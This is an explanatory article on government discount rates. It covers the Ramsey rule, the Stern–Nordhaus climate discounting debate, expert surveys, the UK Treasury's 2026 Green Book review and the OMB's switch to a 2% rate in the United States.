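# Government discount rates and the value of preventing future catastrophe

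## What is a social discount rate, and why did Stern and Nordhaus choose different ones?

A social discount rate is the annual percentage by which a government reduces the value of future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. Finance ministries and regulators use it in cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a railway, a flood barrier or a limit on pollution is worth its cost. Most such projects cost money now and bring benefits later, a few of them over a century or more, so the choice of rate often determines which ones are judged worthwhile. The choice matters most for measures against distant disasters, because the costs come immediately and many of the people who would benefit are not yet alive. Governments state the rate in real terms, meaning after inflation.

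### Present value and the reasons for discounting

To find what a future benefit is worth today, an analyst multiplies it by a discount factor, which is 1/(1+r)^t for a benefit t years away at a constant annual rate r. A project's present value is the sum of its discounted costs and benefits. A benefit of £1 million that arrives in 100 years has a present value of about £138,000 at a rate of 2% and about £1,150 at 7%, so a government using 7% would refuse to pay even £2,000 today to secure it.

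Economists discount future benefits for four separate reasons, and treating them as one causes much confusion. First, future people will probably be richer than present people, so an extra pound will do less for them. Second, capital earns a return, so a government that invests a pound productively can hand over more than a pound later. Third, the future beneficiaries may never exist, because a disaster may end their society first. Fourth, some people hold that later wellbeing counts for less simply because it is later. Only this last reason, which economists call pure time preference, gives two equally well-off people different weights because of when they live.

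Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, supplied the standard way of combining these considerations in a 1928 paper on saving. Suppose that social welfare is the sum of people's wellbeing over time, and that wellbeing t years from now carries a weight of e^(−δt), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. Suppose also that an extra pound does less good the richer its recipient is. The parameter μ, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how quickly that happens. If μ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra pound; if μ is 2, a quarter as much. When consumption per person grows at a rate g, a pound in year t therefore adds e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) as much to welfare as a pound today. Its value falls each year at the rate

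r = δ + μg

which economists call the Ramsey rule. The chance that nobody will be there to benefit fits in easily. A constant yearly risk of extinction shrinks the expected value of later benefits exactly as δ does, and many authors fold it into δ. The same symbol can thus stand for an ethical judgement, for a forecast, or for both.

A rate built in this way is a social time preference rate, which is based on how society should value consumption at different dates. A social opportunity cost rate is based on what the money would earn elsewhere. At 5% a year, £1 grows to about £131 in a century, so a project that turns £1 into £50 of avoided damage over the same period looks like a poor use of the pound. That argument depends on somebody actually making the other investment and reinvesting the proceeds for people living a century later. The two approaches give the same rate in an idealised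 economy without taxes or risk, where people save the optimal amount. In real economies they give different rates, and there is no single market return to use. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, worked with about 1% for US Treasury bills and about 7% for shares. The UK Treasury follows the time preference approach, while the US rates of 3% and 7% come from market returns.

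### Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's market returns

The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the British government had commissioned. The review called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions, at a cost of about 1% of world output a year. Most economists who had modelled the problem preferred to start with small cuts and deepen them over the decades. The most prominent of them was William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the climate-economy model DICE.

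Stern set δ at 0.1% and μ at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. He thought a person's date of birth was morally irrelevant, and kept δ above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, used a δ of 1.5% and a μ of 2, chosen so that his model would reproduce the returns people earn on capital. With growth (g) of 2%, the rule δ + μg gives a rate of 5.5%. The rate falls as growth slows, and Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put Nordhaus's long-run rate at 4.5%. According to Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, Nordhaus had until then set μ at 1 and started δ at 3%, letting it decline to about 1% over 300 years. He could change both parameters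 because a market return fixes only the total, δ + μg.

William Cline had already reached nearly the same low rate as Stern in a 1992 book, and had the same argument with Nordhaus. Weitzman offered a higher rate, based on a "trio of twos", as his rough guess at what most economists would find reasonable. The table shows the present value of a £1 million benefit in 100 years at each rate.

| | δ | μ | Growth | Rate | Present value |
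|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | £226,000 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Nordhaus, long run | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | £12,300 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | £2,900 |

To test how much of the disagreement about climate policy came from these parameters rather than from different views of the climate, Nordhaus put Stern's δ into DICE and left the rest of the model alone. Dasgupta, who had the figures from Nordhaus, reported the results as the damage done by one extra ton of carbon. This was about $13 under Nordhaus's own discounting and about $150 with Stern's δ, compared with about $310 in Stern's central case. Changing one ethical parameter thus multiplied the figure by nearly twelve, and the other differences between the models accounted for a further factor of two. The climate assumptions also mattered. When Nordhaus used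 Stern's δ and also made the worst case in DICE slightly more alarming, the figure rose to $400, above Stern's own.

Weitzman reduced the question to whether to give up 1% of output now to avoid losing 5% of output in a hundred years. Because output grows, the answer depends on the discount rate minus the growth rate, which the Ramsey rule gives as δ + (μ − 1)g. Stern set μ to 1, so this difference is just δ, and the benefits are 4.5 times the costs whatever the growth rate. With the trio of twos, the benefits are about a tenth of the costs.

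Nordhaus's most effective illustration uses the same property. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would lower world consumption by 0.1% from the year 2200 onwards, forever. With Stern's parameters, people today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. With μ at 1, a 0.1% loss in any future year counts as much as a 0.1% loss this year, apart from the small reduction for δ. An endless run of such losses starting now would therefore be worth one full year's consumption (the 0.1% loss divided by a δ of 0.1%), and the wait until 2200 reduces this to about 82%. The answer falls to 56% because a sacrifice that large hurts more than in proportion to its size. With Nordhaus's δ and μ, and Stern's growth rate, removing the same wrinkle is worth less than 0.02% of a year's consumption.

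The example is a fair criticism, since the people relieved of the wrinkle would be about twelve times richer than those who paid to remove it. But its force depends on two features that a reader may miss. Half of the benefit comes after about the year 2890, so anyone who doubts that a policy can be relied on for nine centuries will discount it for reasons that have little to do with ethics. The example also assumes that growth continues undisturbed. If a catastrophe left the people of 2200 poorer than those of today, a high μ would argue for paying more.

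### Does later wellbeing count for less?

Stern's position on δ is an old one. Ramsey called the discounting of later wellbeing "ethically indefensible", and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod agreed. On this view, a government should count each person's wellbeing equally, and when someone lives is no better a reason to count it less than where they live. Even a modest δ has a large effect over centuries. At 1.5%, the wellbeing of a person living 200 years from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a present person's, and that of a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a thousandth as much.

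Economists usually object that the discount rate should reflect the public's values rather than the analyst's. People show some preference for the present when they save and invest. Weitzman complained that Cline and Stern had replaced this evidence with the judgements of a "philosopher-king", when an economist's job is to keep personal preferences apart from those of the public. Stern replied that market rates are poor evidence here. Savers mostly weigh their own later consumption against their own present consumption, which tells us little about what they owe to strangers in 2150, who cannot take part in today's markets. Stern's later paper, *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* (2013), blamed much of the confusion on analysts who had overlooked such problems with market information and had paid too little attention to how large the damages might be. The size of the damages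 also affects the rate itself, because the Ramsey rule values small changes along a given path of growth, and a disaster big enough to lower g lowers the discount rate as well.

The market evidence is also weaker than Nordhaus's side of the argument requires. An account of people's preferences should explain both the return on safe assets and the much higher return on shares. Weitzman calculated that the standard model would need a δ of about 151% a year and a μ of about 150 to do this. Nobody proposes basing climate policy on those values. Economists have known of this mismatch for decades without agreeing on a solution, so an analyst who sets δ and μ to match the market return must first choose which return to use.

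There are also moral arguments for a positive δ. In a survey of philosophers discussed below, one respondent thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to those who are nearer and dearer to us. This may justify favouring one's children over remote descendants. It is less clear that it justifies discounting by a constant percentage per year, or that a state should be partial in the way a parent is. The more troubling argument, made by an economist who accepted Stern's δ, is that a δ near zero would require too much sacrifice from people today.

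### Dasgupta's objection to μ = 1

Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge had "little problem" with Stern's 0.1% rate of pure time preference. He objected that Stern combined strict equality between generations with near-indifference to inequality between rich and poor, since a μ of 1 gives only mild priority to the worse off. If later generations will be much richer, this combination requires the relatively poor to make large transfers to the relatively rich.

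Dasgupta asked how much a society with Stern's parameters ought to save if investment returned 4% a year. In a simple model where all growth comes from saving, the optimal share of output is (r − δ)/(μr). With Stern's δ of 0.1% and μ of 1, this is (4 − 0.1)/4, or 97.5%. Britain was saving about 15%. Dasgupta considered the result absurd and rejected the parameters because of it. Raising μ to 2 lowers the share to about 49%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to about 33%, so the absurd result depends mostly on the low μ. But the model overstates the optimal share because it leaves out new technology, which can make later generations richer whether or not anybody saves for them. The example therefore shows that a low δ and a low μ together can imply very heavy sacrifices, but not that they imply saving 97.5% of output in the real economy.

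A higher μ can favour early action as well as delay, because the parameter also measures aversion to risk. Someone who cares a great deal about the poor will also care about futures in which everybody is poor. Dasgupta pointed out that raising μ could justify spending either less or more than Stern's 1% of output, depending on whether the danger of very bad outcomes outweighs the expected growth. He criticised Stern for not publishing a test of how the conclusions changed with μ. Stern added one in a postscript, but Weitzman thought it half-hearted.

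### Weitzman's case for Stern's conclusion

Weitzman agreed with the critics that Stern's parameters were extreme, but he thought Stern might be "right for the wrong reasons", because both sides had treated the discount rate as known.

Suppose an analyst thinks 6% and 1.4% are equally likely to be the right discount rate. To find the expected value today of a future pound, the analyst must average the discount factors rather than the rates. Over a century, the factor is about 0.002 at 6% and about 0.25 at 1.4%. Their average is about 0.12, which corresponds to a constant rate of roughly 2%, well below the 3.7% average of the two rates. The factor at 6% adds almost nothing to the average, so the result depends mostly on the lower rate, and increasingly so over longer horizons. An economist who gives Stern only an even chance of being right should therefore discount benefits a century away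 at a rate much closer to his than to his critics'.

A similar calculation applies to risk. If a project pays off mainly when the economy is already doing well, its benefits reach people who need them less, and the proper comparison is the high return on shares; if its benefits are unrelated to the state of the economy, the proper comparison is the low return on safe assets. Nordhaus had long argued for using the return on shares. Most climate models, including the one Stern used, assume that the benefits of preventing damage rise with the economy, because they make damages a fixed percentage of output at any given temperature. Weitzman saw no strong reason for that assumption. Much of the harm would fall on what he called the "outdoor" parts of life, such as tropical farming, coasts and natural habitats, which depend little on progress in computing or medicine. He got a discount rate of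 1.7% by giving the two returns equal weight over a century. He did not defend the equal weights, and the calculation shows only how much the rate depends on an assumption that few modellers had examined.

Weitzman's third argument goes beyond the choice of a discount rate. He took from the UN climate panel's 2007 report a probability of very roughly 3% that the world would warm by more than 6°C within a century. Discounting at a market return assumes that society could invest the money elsewhere and use the proceeds to compensate the victims. Those proceeds could plausibly pay for air conditioning and sea walls, but they are much less likely to make up for a wrecked biosphere. Spending to cut emissions is then better seen as insurance against ruin than as a transfer from one generation to a richer one, an idea Weitzman later developed into a theorem about catastrophic tails. His advice was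 more cautious than Stern's. He wanted steadily tightening emissions cuts and substantial funding to detect a runaway change early and plan a response, and he left open whether waiting for better information would be too risky.

### Where experts stand now

To find out how widely economists shared either view, Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 gave figures. The median recommendation for projects with effects beyond 100 years was 2%, and the mean was 2.27%. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of respondents were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three-quarters accepted 2%.

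The experts agreed less on the components. Zero was the most common answer for δ, and 38% of the economists put it at 0.1% or below, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. The median for μ was 1, Stern's value. Most respondents did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. When the researchers put each expert's own δ, μ and growth forecast into the formula, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Experts whose comments raised uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature tended to recommend lower rates, which may explain the gap. The survey's estimates also imply that an economist who relied entirely on market returns would choose a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on justice between generations.

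Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. The mean recommendation was again 2.27%, and all but one of the philosophers who gave a range were comfortable with 2%. They reached these figures by different reasoning. Their median δ was zero, and they wanted ethical considerations to carry 78.5% of the weight in setting the rate, against 61.5% among the economists. Many of them rejected adding up discounted wellbeing altogether. The match is only tentative evidence of agreement, because only 29 philosophers replied and 15 gave any figures. When Nesje and colleagues ran each group's median views through an updated climate-economy model, the best policy in both cases held warming to 1.5°C by 2100, much closer to Stern's programme than to the gradual start that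 Nordhaus had recommended.

These surveys do not quite settle the dispute in Stern's favour, because they asked for a risk-free rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for uncertainty, whereas Nordhaus's figure reflected the return on risky capital. The newest comparison, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), written for the UK Treasury, separates the risk-free rate from the premium for risk. It derives a risk-free rate of 1.875% from social time preference and one of about 2% from government bond yields. For the extra return that an average public project should earn because of its risk, the first approach gives 0.5% and the second 1.9%. At 2026 yields, then, followers of Stern's method and of Nordhaus's could discount a safe benefit in Britain at almost the same rate, and would disagree mainly about how much to add for risk.

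## What rate does the UK Treasury require, and why did it change in 2026?

British officials take their discount rate from a single manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury last revised on 28 October 2026. Government departments and their agencies must follow it when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it to assess new regulations. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, and many English local authorities require its use. The manual covers only how to compare options. Ministers choose the objectives and make the decisions, so they can approve a project with a poor present value if they think other reasons outweigh it.

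### The 3.5% rate of 2003

Until 2003 the Treasury used a social opportunity cost rate. Freeman and Groom trace that practice to the early 1970s, when nationalised industries earned much lower returns than private firms and the Treasury wanted to close the gap. In 2003 it switched to social time preference and built its rate from the Ramsey rule, with an extra term called L:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

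The 2% for growth was the average annual rise in real consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. More than half of the discount rate therefore came from assuming that people would keep getting richer at that pace. L mainly represented catastrophic risk.

The 3.5% rate applied only to the first 30 years. The rate then fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, analysts have counted costs and benefits only up to 125 years, according to HM Treasury's terms of reference for the 2026 review. Each rate applied only to the years in its own band, so an analyst discounted a benefit in year 40 at 3.5% for 30 years and at 3.0% for 10, which gave a discount factor of about 0.27.

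There were two exceptions. Health benefits had their own rate of 1.5%, because the Treasury held that an extra year of good health does not lose value as people grow richer. The term μg therefore drops out, leaving 0.5% for δ and 1% for L. For projects with effects across generations, analysts also repeated the calculation with δ at zero, which lowered the starting rate to 3.0% and showed how far the result depended on pure time preference. In February 2026 the Treasury added tables of health factors and reduced long-term factors to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013). That month's edition of the Green Book also advised another sensitivity test on the discount rate, which the Department for Transport adopted for its own appraisals, according to its *Forthcoming change* (2026).

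### Why the rate falls for distant years

A declining schedule follows from uncertainty about growth, rather than from a concession to future generations. It is calculated by averaging the discount factors, as Weitzman did with his two rates.

Suppose consumption per person will grow forever at either 3% or 1% a year, with equal probability. With the Treasury's 2003 values for the other terms, the discount rate is 4.5% if growth is fast and 2.5% if it is slow. The last column of the table shows how quickly the average discount factor is falling at each date, which is the rate an analyst should apply to the following year.

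| Years from now | Factor if growth is fast | Factor if growth is slow | Average factor | Rate for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.267 | 0.477 | 0.372 | 3.2% |
| 75 | 0.037 | 0.157 | 0.097 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 0.0037 | 2.5% |

At the start both cases carry equal weight, so the rate lies midway between their two rates. By year 100 the slow-growth case supplies about seven-eighths of the average, and the rate has moved most of the way to 2.5%. This makes economic sense because people in the slow-growth case would be poorer and would gain more from the project's benefits.

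The result depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If growth jumped at random between 3% and 1% every year, good and bad years would largely cancel out over a century, and the rate would stay at about 3.5%. Uncertainty about interest rates works the same way, and the Treasury based its 2003 schedule on models of historical US interest rates.

Freeman and Groom replaced the American data with British consumption figures from 1830 to 2025. They found that fluctuations in those figures were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The rate declined strongly only when they allowed for a possible shift in the long-run pattern of growth. Many of the people they surveyed expected something like this, with growth slowing from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With the review's value for μ, that slowdown alone would lower the rate by about 0.6 percentage points.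 In their model, the rate fell by 0.75 points over 100 years and little afterwards, compared with a full point in the old schedule. The decline therefore depends more on judgements about what kinds of economy are possible than on measured fluctuations.

### A lower risk-free rate

A 2025 review of the Green Book found that several groups were unhappy with its approach to discounting. In December 2025 the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, James Murray, appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to examine that approach. They surveyed users and other interested parties, consulted academic experts, and reported on 30 June 2026. Most survey respondents wanted to keep the social time preference approach, as did the research centre CETEx in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom agreed, but checked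 the resulting rate against market returns.

The table sets out their changes to the risk-free rate and to the addition for risk.

| Term | Value since 2003 | Range the review found plausible | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Consumption growth (g) | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
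| Rare disasters (R) | none | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Addition for risk (L) | 1% | | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | | 3% |

The lower growth figure matches consumption growth over the past 50 years and the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. The higher μ brings the discount rate into line with the Green Book's method for comparing rich and poor people living at the same time, which already gives extra weight to the poor using a similar parameter set at 1.3. Freeman and Groom saw no reason to treat inequality between generations differently from inequality within them, and proposed 1.25 for both.

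These two changes nearly cancel out. Slower growth lowers the risk-free rate by half a point, and the higher μ reverses most of that, leaving 2.375% against the old 2.5%. Most of the fall to 1.875% comes from the new term for rare disasters. The ordinary Ramsey rule uses only expected growth. If there is also a small chance of a deep depression or another collapse in living standards, people have reason to save more as a precaution, and a guaranteed future pound is worth more. Freeman and Groom put this effect at half a point, the middle of a range from zero to a full point.

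The Ramsey rule alone could not settle the risk-free rate, because it gives 0% with the lowest plausible value of every term and 3.1% with the highest. Freeman and Groom warned against reading the rule too literally and compared its result with other evidence. In June 2026, inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years, 2.2% over twenty or thirty, and 2.0% over forty. Freeman and Groom's survey and much of the guidance used abroad also supported a rate of about 2%, so they rounded the rule's result up to 2%.

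The agreement with bond yields is partly due to timing. For years real yields had been far below the Green Book's risk-free rate, which Freeman and Groom attribute to special factors such as the Bank of England's bond purchases. They see a large gap as a warning that growth forecasts may be wrong, so they want the Treasury to review the rate at least every five years, and sooner if real yields stay negative for a sustained period.

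### How L changed its meaning

Freeman and Groom kept L at 1% but gave it a different justification. The Treasury had first explained it mainly as the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's benefits. By 2026 it covered the risks of human extinction, of individuals dying, and of a project becoming obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. If L is treated as the yearly chance of losing a project's benefits, 1% adds up to about 63% over a century. That may be reasonable for a computer system, which new technology can soon replace, but it is hard to believe for a sea wall. The 1% rate is also ten times the annual extinction risk that Stern had assumed.

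The review dealt with these risks separately. Analysts would allow for obsolescence when they forecast a project's benefits, where they can judge it case by case. Individual mortality would no longer affect the rate. Disasters that impoverish society would affect it through R and, for some projects, through the addition for risk. Under the old reasoning, a chance of disaster raised the discount rate because the benefits might never arrive, but under the new reasoning it lowers the rate because survivors would be poorer and would need the benefits more. The new formula has no separate term for human extinction.

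L became a premium for systematic risk, meaning the extent to which a project's benefits rise and fall with the whole economy. The main argument against any such premium had been a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind. It holds that a government has so many projects, and spreads their risks over so many people, that it can ignore the risk of each one. This works for a tunnel that runs into bad rock, since the loss to each taxpayer is tiny and other projects will go better than expected, but not for risks that affect every project together. A commuter railway that loses passengers in a recession provides the least benefit when people are already worse off, and other public projects are likely to disappoint at the same time. Freeman and Groom concluded that the latest evidence made the theorem difficult to support.

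They had more trouble deciding how large the premium should be. The standard welfare model derives it from how closely a project's benefits follow consumption, and gives a very low figure because total consumption is fairly stable. Allowing for rare disasters and other sources of risk raised the estimate to 0.5%. For a market estimate, they multiplied the extra return on UK shares, about 5%, by 0.4 to 0.5, because the average public project is less sensitive to the economy than shares are. They then reduced the result to 1.9% because governments avoid some of the costs that private investors face, such as taxes. Survey respondents favoured about 1%, and comparable guidance abroad ranged from 0% to 2%. The recommended 1% is a compromise between the two estimates, which differ almost fourfold, and it matches the old L only by coincidence.

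In theory each project should have its own premium, and many of the experts consulted argued strongly for this. Freeman and Groom did not recommend it because Britain has little good evidence on how different kinds of public project respond to the economy. Some other countries publish such figures, but officials there often haven't used them, even in departments that would have gained from a lower rate.

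### The lower rate for social insurance projects

The review made one important exception, for what it called social insurance projects. These bring little benefit in most years and the most when society is doing badly. Pandemic preparedness is the main example, and Freeman and Groom also mention defences against the largest terrorist attacks and investments that protect society in war.

Projects that pay out mainly after a disaster deserve a lower rate because an extra pound does more good when people are poorer. Suppose there is a 95% chance that life goes on as normal and a 5% chance of a disaster that halves everybody's consumption. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does about 2.4 times as much good after the disaster as in normal times. A project that pays £100 in either case is then worth about £107, measured in pounds of normal times. A project that pays £2,000 after a disaster and nothing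 otherwise also has an expected payment of £100, but is worth about £238. Adding the usual 1% for risk would lower the second project's estimated value, even though paying out after a disaster makes it more valuable.

Freeman and Groom therefore recommended subtracting 0.5% from the risk-free rate for these projects instead of adding 1%. This gives a rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1.0% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125. Departments would need the Treasury's consent to use it.

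The logic is sound, but a lower discount rate is a crude way to apply it, because it adds little to the value of benefits that come soon. Using 1.5% instead of 3% raises the present value of a benefit 30 years away by 55%, but raises that of a benefit five years away by only 8%. In the example, a payment after a disaster is worth more than twice as much as a safe payment, however soon the disaster comes. Freeman and Groom point out that analysts can instead adjust the forecast benefits for risk and leave the discount rate alone. For disasters that could strike within a few years, that method would capture much more of the value of preparing.

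It may also be hard to agree on which projects qualify. The review cites climate economics as a field that has long used this reasoning to justify cutting emissions. But, as Weitzman complained, most climate models assume that the benefits of preventing damage rise with the economy, which would make emissions cuts ordinary risky projects. A department asking for the lower rate would have to persuade the Treasury that its benefits come overwhelmingly in bad times.

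### Health, fairness and the very long run

Freeman and Groom wanted to end the separate discount rate for health. Departments would express health benefits in pounds, let the value of health rise as people grow richer, and discount the result at the headline rate. They argued that this would make no material difference if the value of health rose by 2% a year. That is true at the old headline rate of 3.5%, because subtracting 2% gives the existing health rate of 1.5%. At the new headline rate of 3%, the same method gives an effective rate of about 1%, which would increase the present value of a health benefit 30 years away by about 17%.

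They also recommended abolishing the test with δ at zero, along with all other sensitivity tests on the discount rate. In their view, a present value should express the Treasury's single best judgement of what is good for society, and giving two answers obscures that judgement. For projects that affect later generations, departments would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could see who gains and when, and consider fairness separately. But ministers would lose the one calculation that showed whether a project failed only because the discount rate gave less weight to people born later.

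The review proposed no discount rate beyond 125 years, because small errors compound. Over that period, an error of half a percentage point in the rate changes a present value by a factor of about 1.8. Departments would instead model directly how a project would change people's wellbeing over time, which Freeman and Groom call explicit welfare analysis. They recommended the same approach for nuclear decommissioning. They also recommended it for projects large enough to alter the growth of the economy, because the Ramsey rule takes growth as given. For irreversible losses, such as extinctions, they preferred methods that put a value on keeping options open.

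### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would lower the discount rate, as Reuters reported in *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget. On 28 October the Treasury issued a revised Green Book and a 19-page response to the review, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, the University of York (2026) reported, and committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

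By that count, ministers did not accept three of the recommendations, but which three is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether they accepted most of the provisions that affect distant or catastrophic risks. The confirmed cut applies to the first 30 years, and even the review's own schedule would cut the rates for years after year 75 by only a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone valuing a longer project should take the later rates from the October 2026 edition of the Green Book, since they may not match the review's.

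| | Before October 2026 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Adopted |
| Years 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | Unconfirmed |
| Years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | Unconfirmed |
| Beyond 125 years | Not counted | Explicit welfare analysis | Unconfirmed |
| Social insurance projects | No special rate | 1.5%, then 1.0%, then 0.75% | Unconfirmed |
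| Health | 1.5% | Standard rate, with the value of health rising over time | Unconfirmed |
| Test with δ at zero | Required for effects across generations | Abolish | Unconfirmed |
| Regular review of the rate | No fixed interval | At least every five years | Adopted |

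## What rates do US agencies use, and what became of the 2% rate?

US agencies take their discount rates from two circulars written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's office that oversees federal spending and regulation. Circular A-4 covers the analysis of regulations, such as limits on air pollution, whose costs fall mostly on firms and households. Circular A-94 covers the government's own spending on levees, roads and similar projects. As of December 2026, agencies use 3% and 7% to analyse regulations, as they did before 2023, but the rate for a levee is harder to establish.

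### The 3% and 7% rates of 2003

OMB issued the first Circular A-4 in September 2003. It applied mainly to rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year (Graham 2004, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*). Agencies had to calculate the net benefits of each such rule at discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

The two rates rest on different assumptions about what people give up to pay for a rule. If a rule raises prices, households consume less, and the appropriate rate is the one at which they trade present consumption for future consumption. OMB estimated it from ten-year government bonds, which had returned about 3% a year after inflation over the previous three decades. If a rule causes firms to invest less, society loses what the investment would have earned, and the appropriate rate is a social opportunity cost rate. OMB set this at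 7% a year, the average pre-tax return on private capital. A benefit 30 years away is worth about three times as much at 3% as at 7%, so a rule with slow benefits could pass a cost-benefit test at 3% and fail it at 7%.

OMB also let agencies repeat the analysis at a lower but positive rate when a rule had important effects on later generations. In doing so, it accepted part of the argument Stern later made against relying on savers' own preferences. The extra analysis was optional, and agencies still had to report results at 3% and 7%.

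### How bond yields produced 2%

The 2003 figures stayed in place for twenty years while interest rates fell. *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023), from OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, notes that one common measure of real bond returns had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003. OMB therefore repeated the old calculation with newer data.

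OMB (2023) averaged the real yield on ten-year government bonds from 1993 to 2022. For 2003 onwards it used inflation-protected bonds, whose yields are already real, and for earlier years it subtracted consumer price inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. The average was 1.7%, which OMB proposed as the new rate in its April 2023 draft. The final version added 0.3 points, making the rate 2%, because OMB had changed from the consumer price index to the price index for personal consumption expenditures, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB preferred the second index because it better reflects how people switch between goods when prices change. That index rises about 0.3 points a year more slowly, so the same bond has a higher real return when measured against it.

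OMB did not use the Ramsey rule to derive the 2% rate, and it deleted a passage in the draft that had offered the rule as an alternative. The rate still matches the 2% risk-free rate that Freeman and Groom recommended in Britain three years later.

For distant years, OMB published a declining schedule of discount rates, based on the same averaging of discount factors that the UK Treasury uses. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the interest rate. In each path, the long-run trend changed at random every year and those changes were permanent, while shorter fluctuations faded. After a century, the changes to the trend typically added up to about two percentage points in either direction, so some paths had rates near zero and others near 4%. The resulting rate is 2.0% for 2023 to 2079, then falls by a tenth of a percentage point every decade or so until it reaches 1.1% for 2164 to 2172.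 A benefit at the end of the schedule is worth about 50% more than it would be at a constant 2%.

### Why OMB dropped the 7% rate

The case for 7% was that regulations can displace investment, which earns more than government bonds do. In 2023, OMB held that agencies should instead correct for displaced investment when they add up costs and benefits, and then discount everything at 2%. The correction uses the shadow price of capital, the value to consumers of one dollar of investment.

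Suppose a rule costs firms $100 million now and brings benefits of $400 million in 50 years. Discounted at 7%, the benefits have a present value of about $14 million, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test. Now suppose the entire cost comes out of investment, and each dollar invested would have produced consumption with a present value of $1.20. The cost is then $120 million, but the benefits discounted at 2% are worth about $149 million, so the rule passes.

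The two methods differ so much because displaced investment raises the cost of the rule once, whereas a higher discount rate reduces the benefits further with each year. Using 7% in this example amounts to assuming that the firms' $100 million would have compounded for 50 years, to about $2.9 billion, without anybody spending the proceeds. Economists at the research organisation Resources for the Future, in *The Shadow Price of Capital*, called the usual rationale for the investment rate "simplistic and often wrong". In 2003, OMB had itself described the shadow price as the analytically preferred method, but the 7% rate was much easier to apply.

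Some economists had also defended 7% as an allowance for risk, since the return on private capital includes a reward for bearing it. The 2023 version of A-4 asked agencies to adjust the benefits for risk before discounting them or, if that was not feasible, to use a risk-adjusted rate. For federal spending, OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) set a default risk premium of 1.1%. Added to the 2% risk-free rate, this gave 3.1% for an ordinary public project, almost the same as the UK's new headline rate.

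### What the reviewers objected to

The consulting firm ICF organised a review of the April draft by nine outside experts and published their reports in *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023). One of the nine, Glenn Blomquist, later compared the reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2024). He found wide agreement that 1.7% was too low and too precise, and that agencies should also test other rates.

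Blomquist also saw a near consensus that the central rate should be about 3%, though the quoted passages support this less clearly. Joseph Cordes and Scott Farrow wanted 3% as the default, and William Pizer arrived at 3% by adding a 1% risk premium to a 2% risk-free rate. But Kenneth Gillingham recommended 2%, Christina Romer thought the risk-free rate lay between 2% and 3%, and Kip Viscusi wanted agencies to report results at both 2% and 3%.

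Several reviewers argued that the bond data were misleading because the Federal Reserve had held interest rates down for much of the period. Viscusi noted in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that the average yield for 1985 to 2014 was about 3%. The reviewers' worry was reasonable in 2023, but yields have not returned to that level. In March 2026, OMB forecast real interest rates for the year of 1.6% on ten-year bonds and 2.0% on thirty-year bonds.

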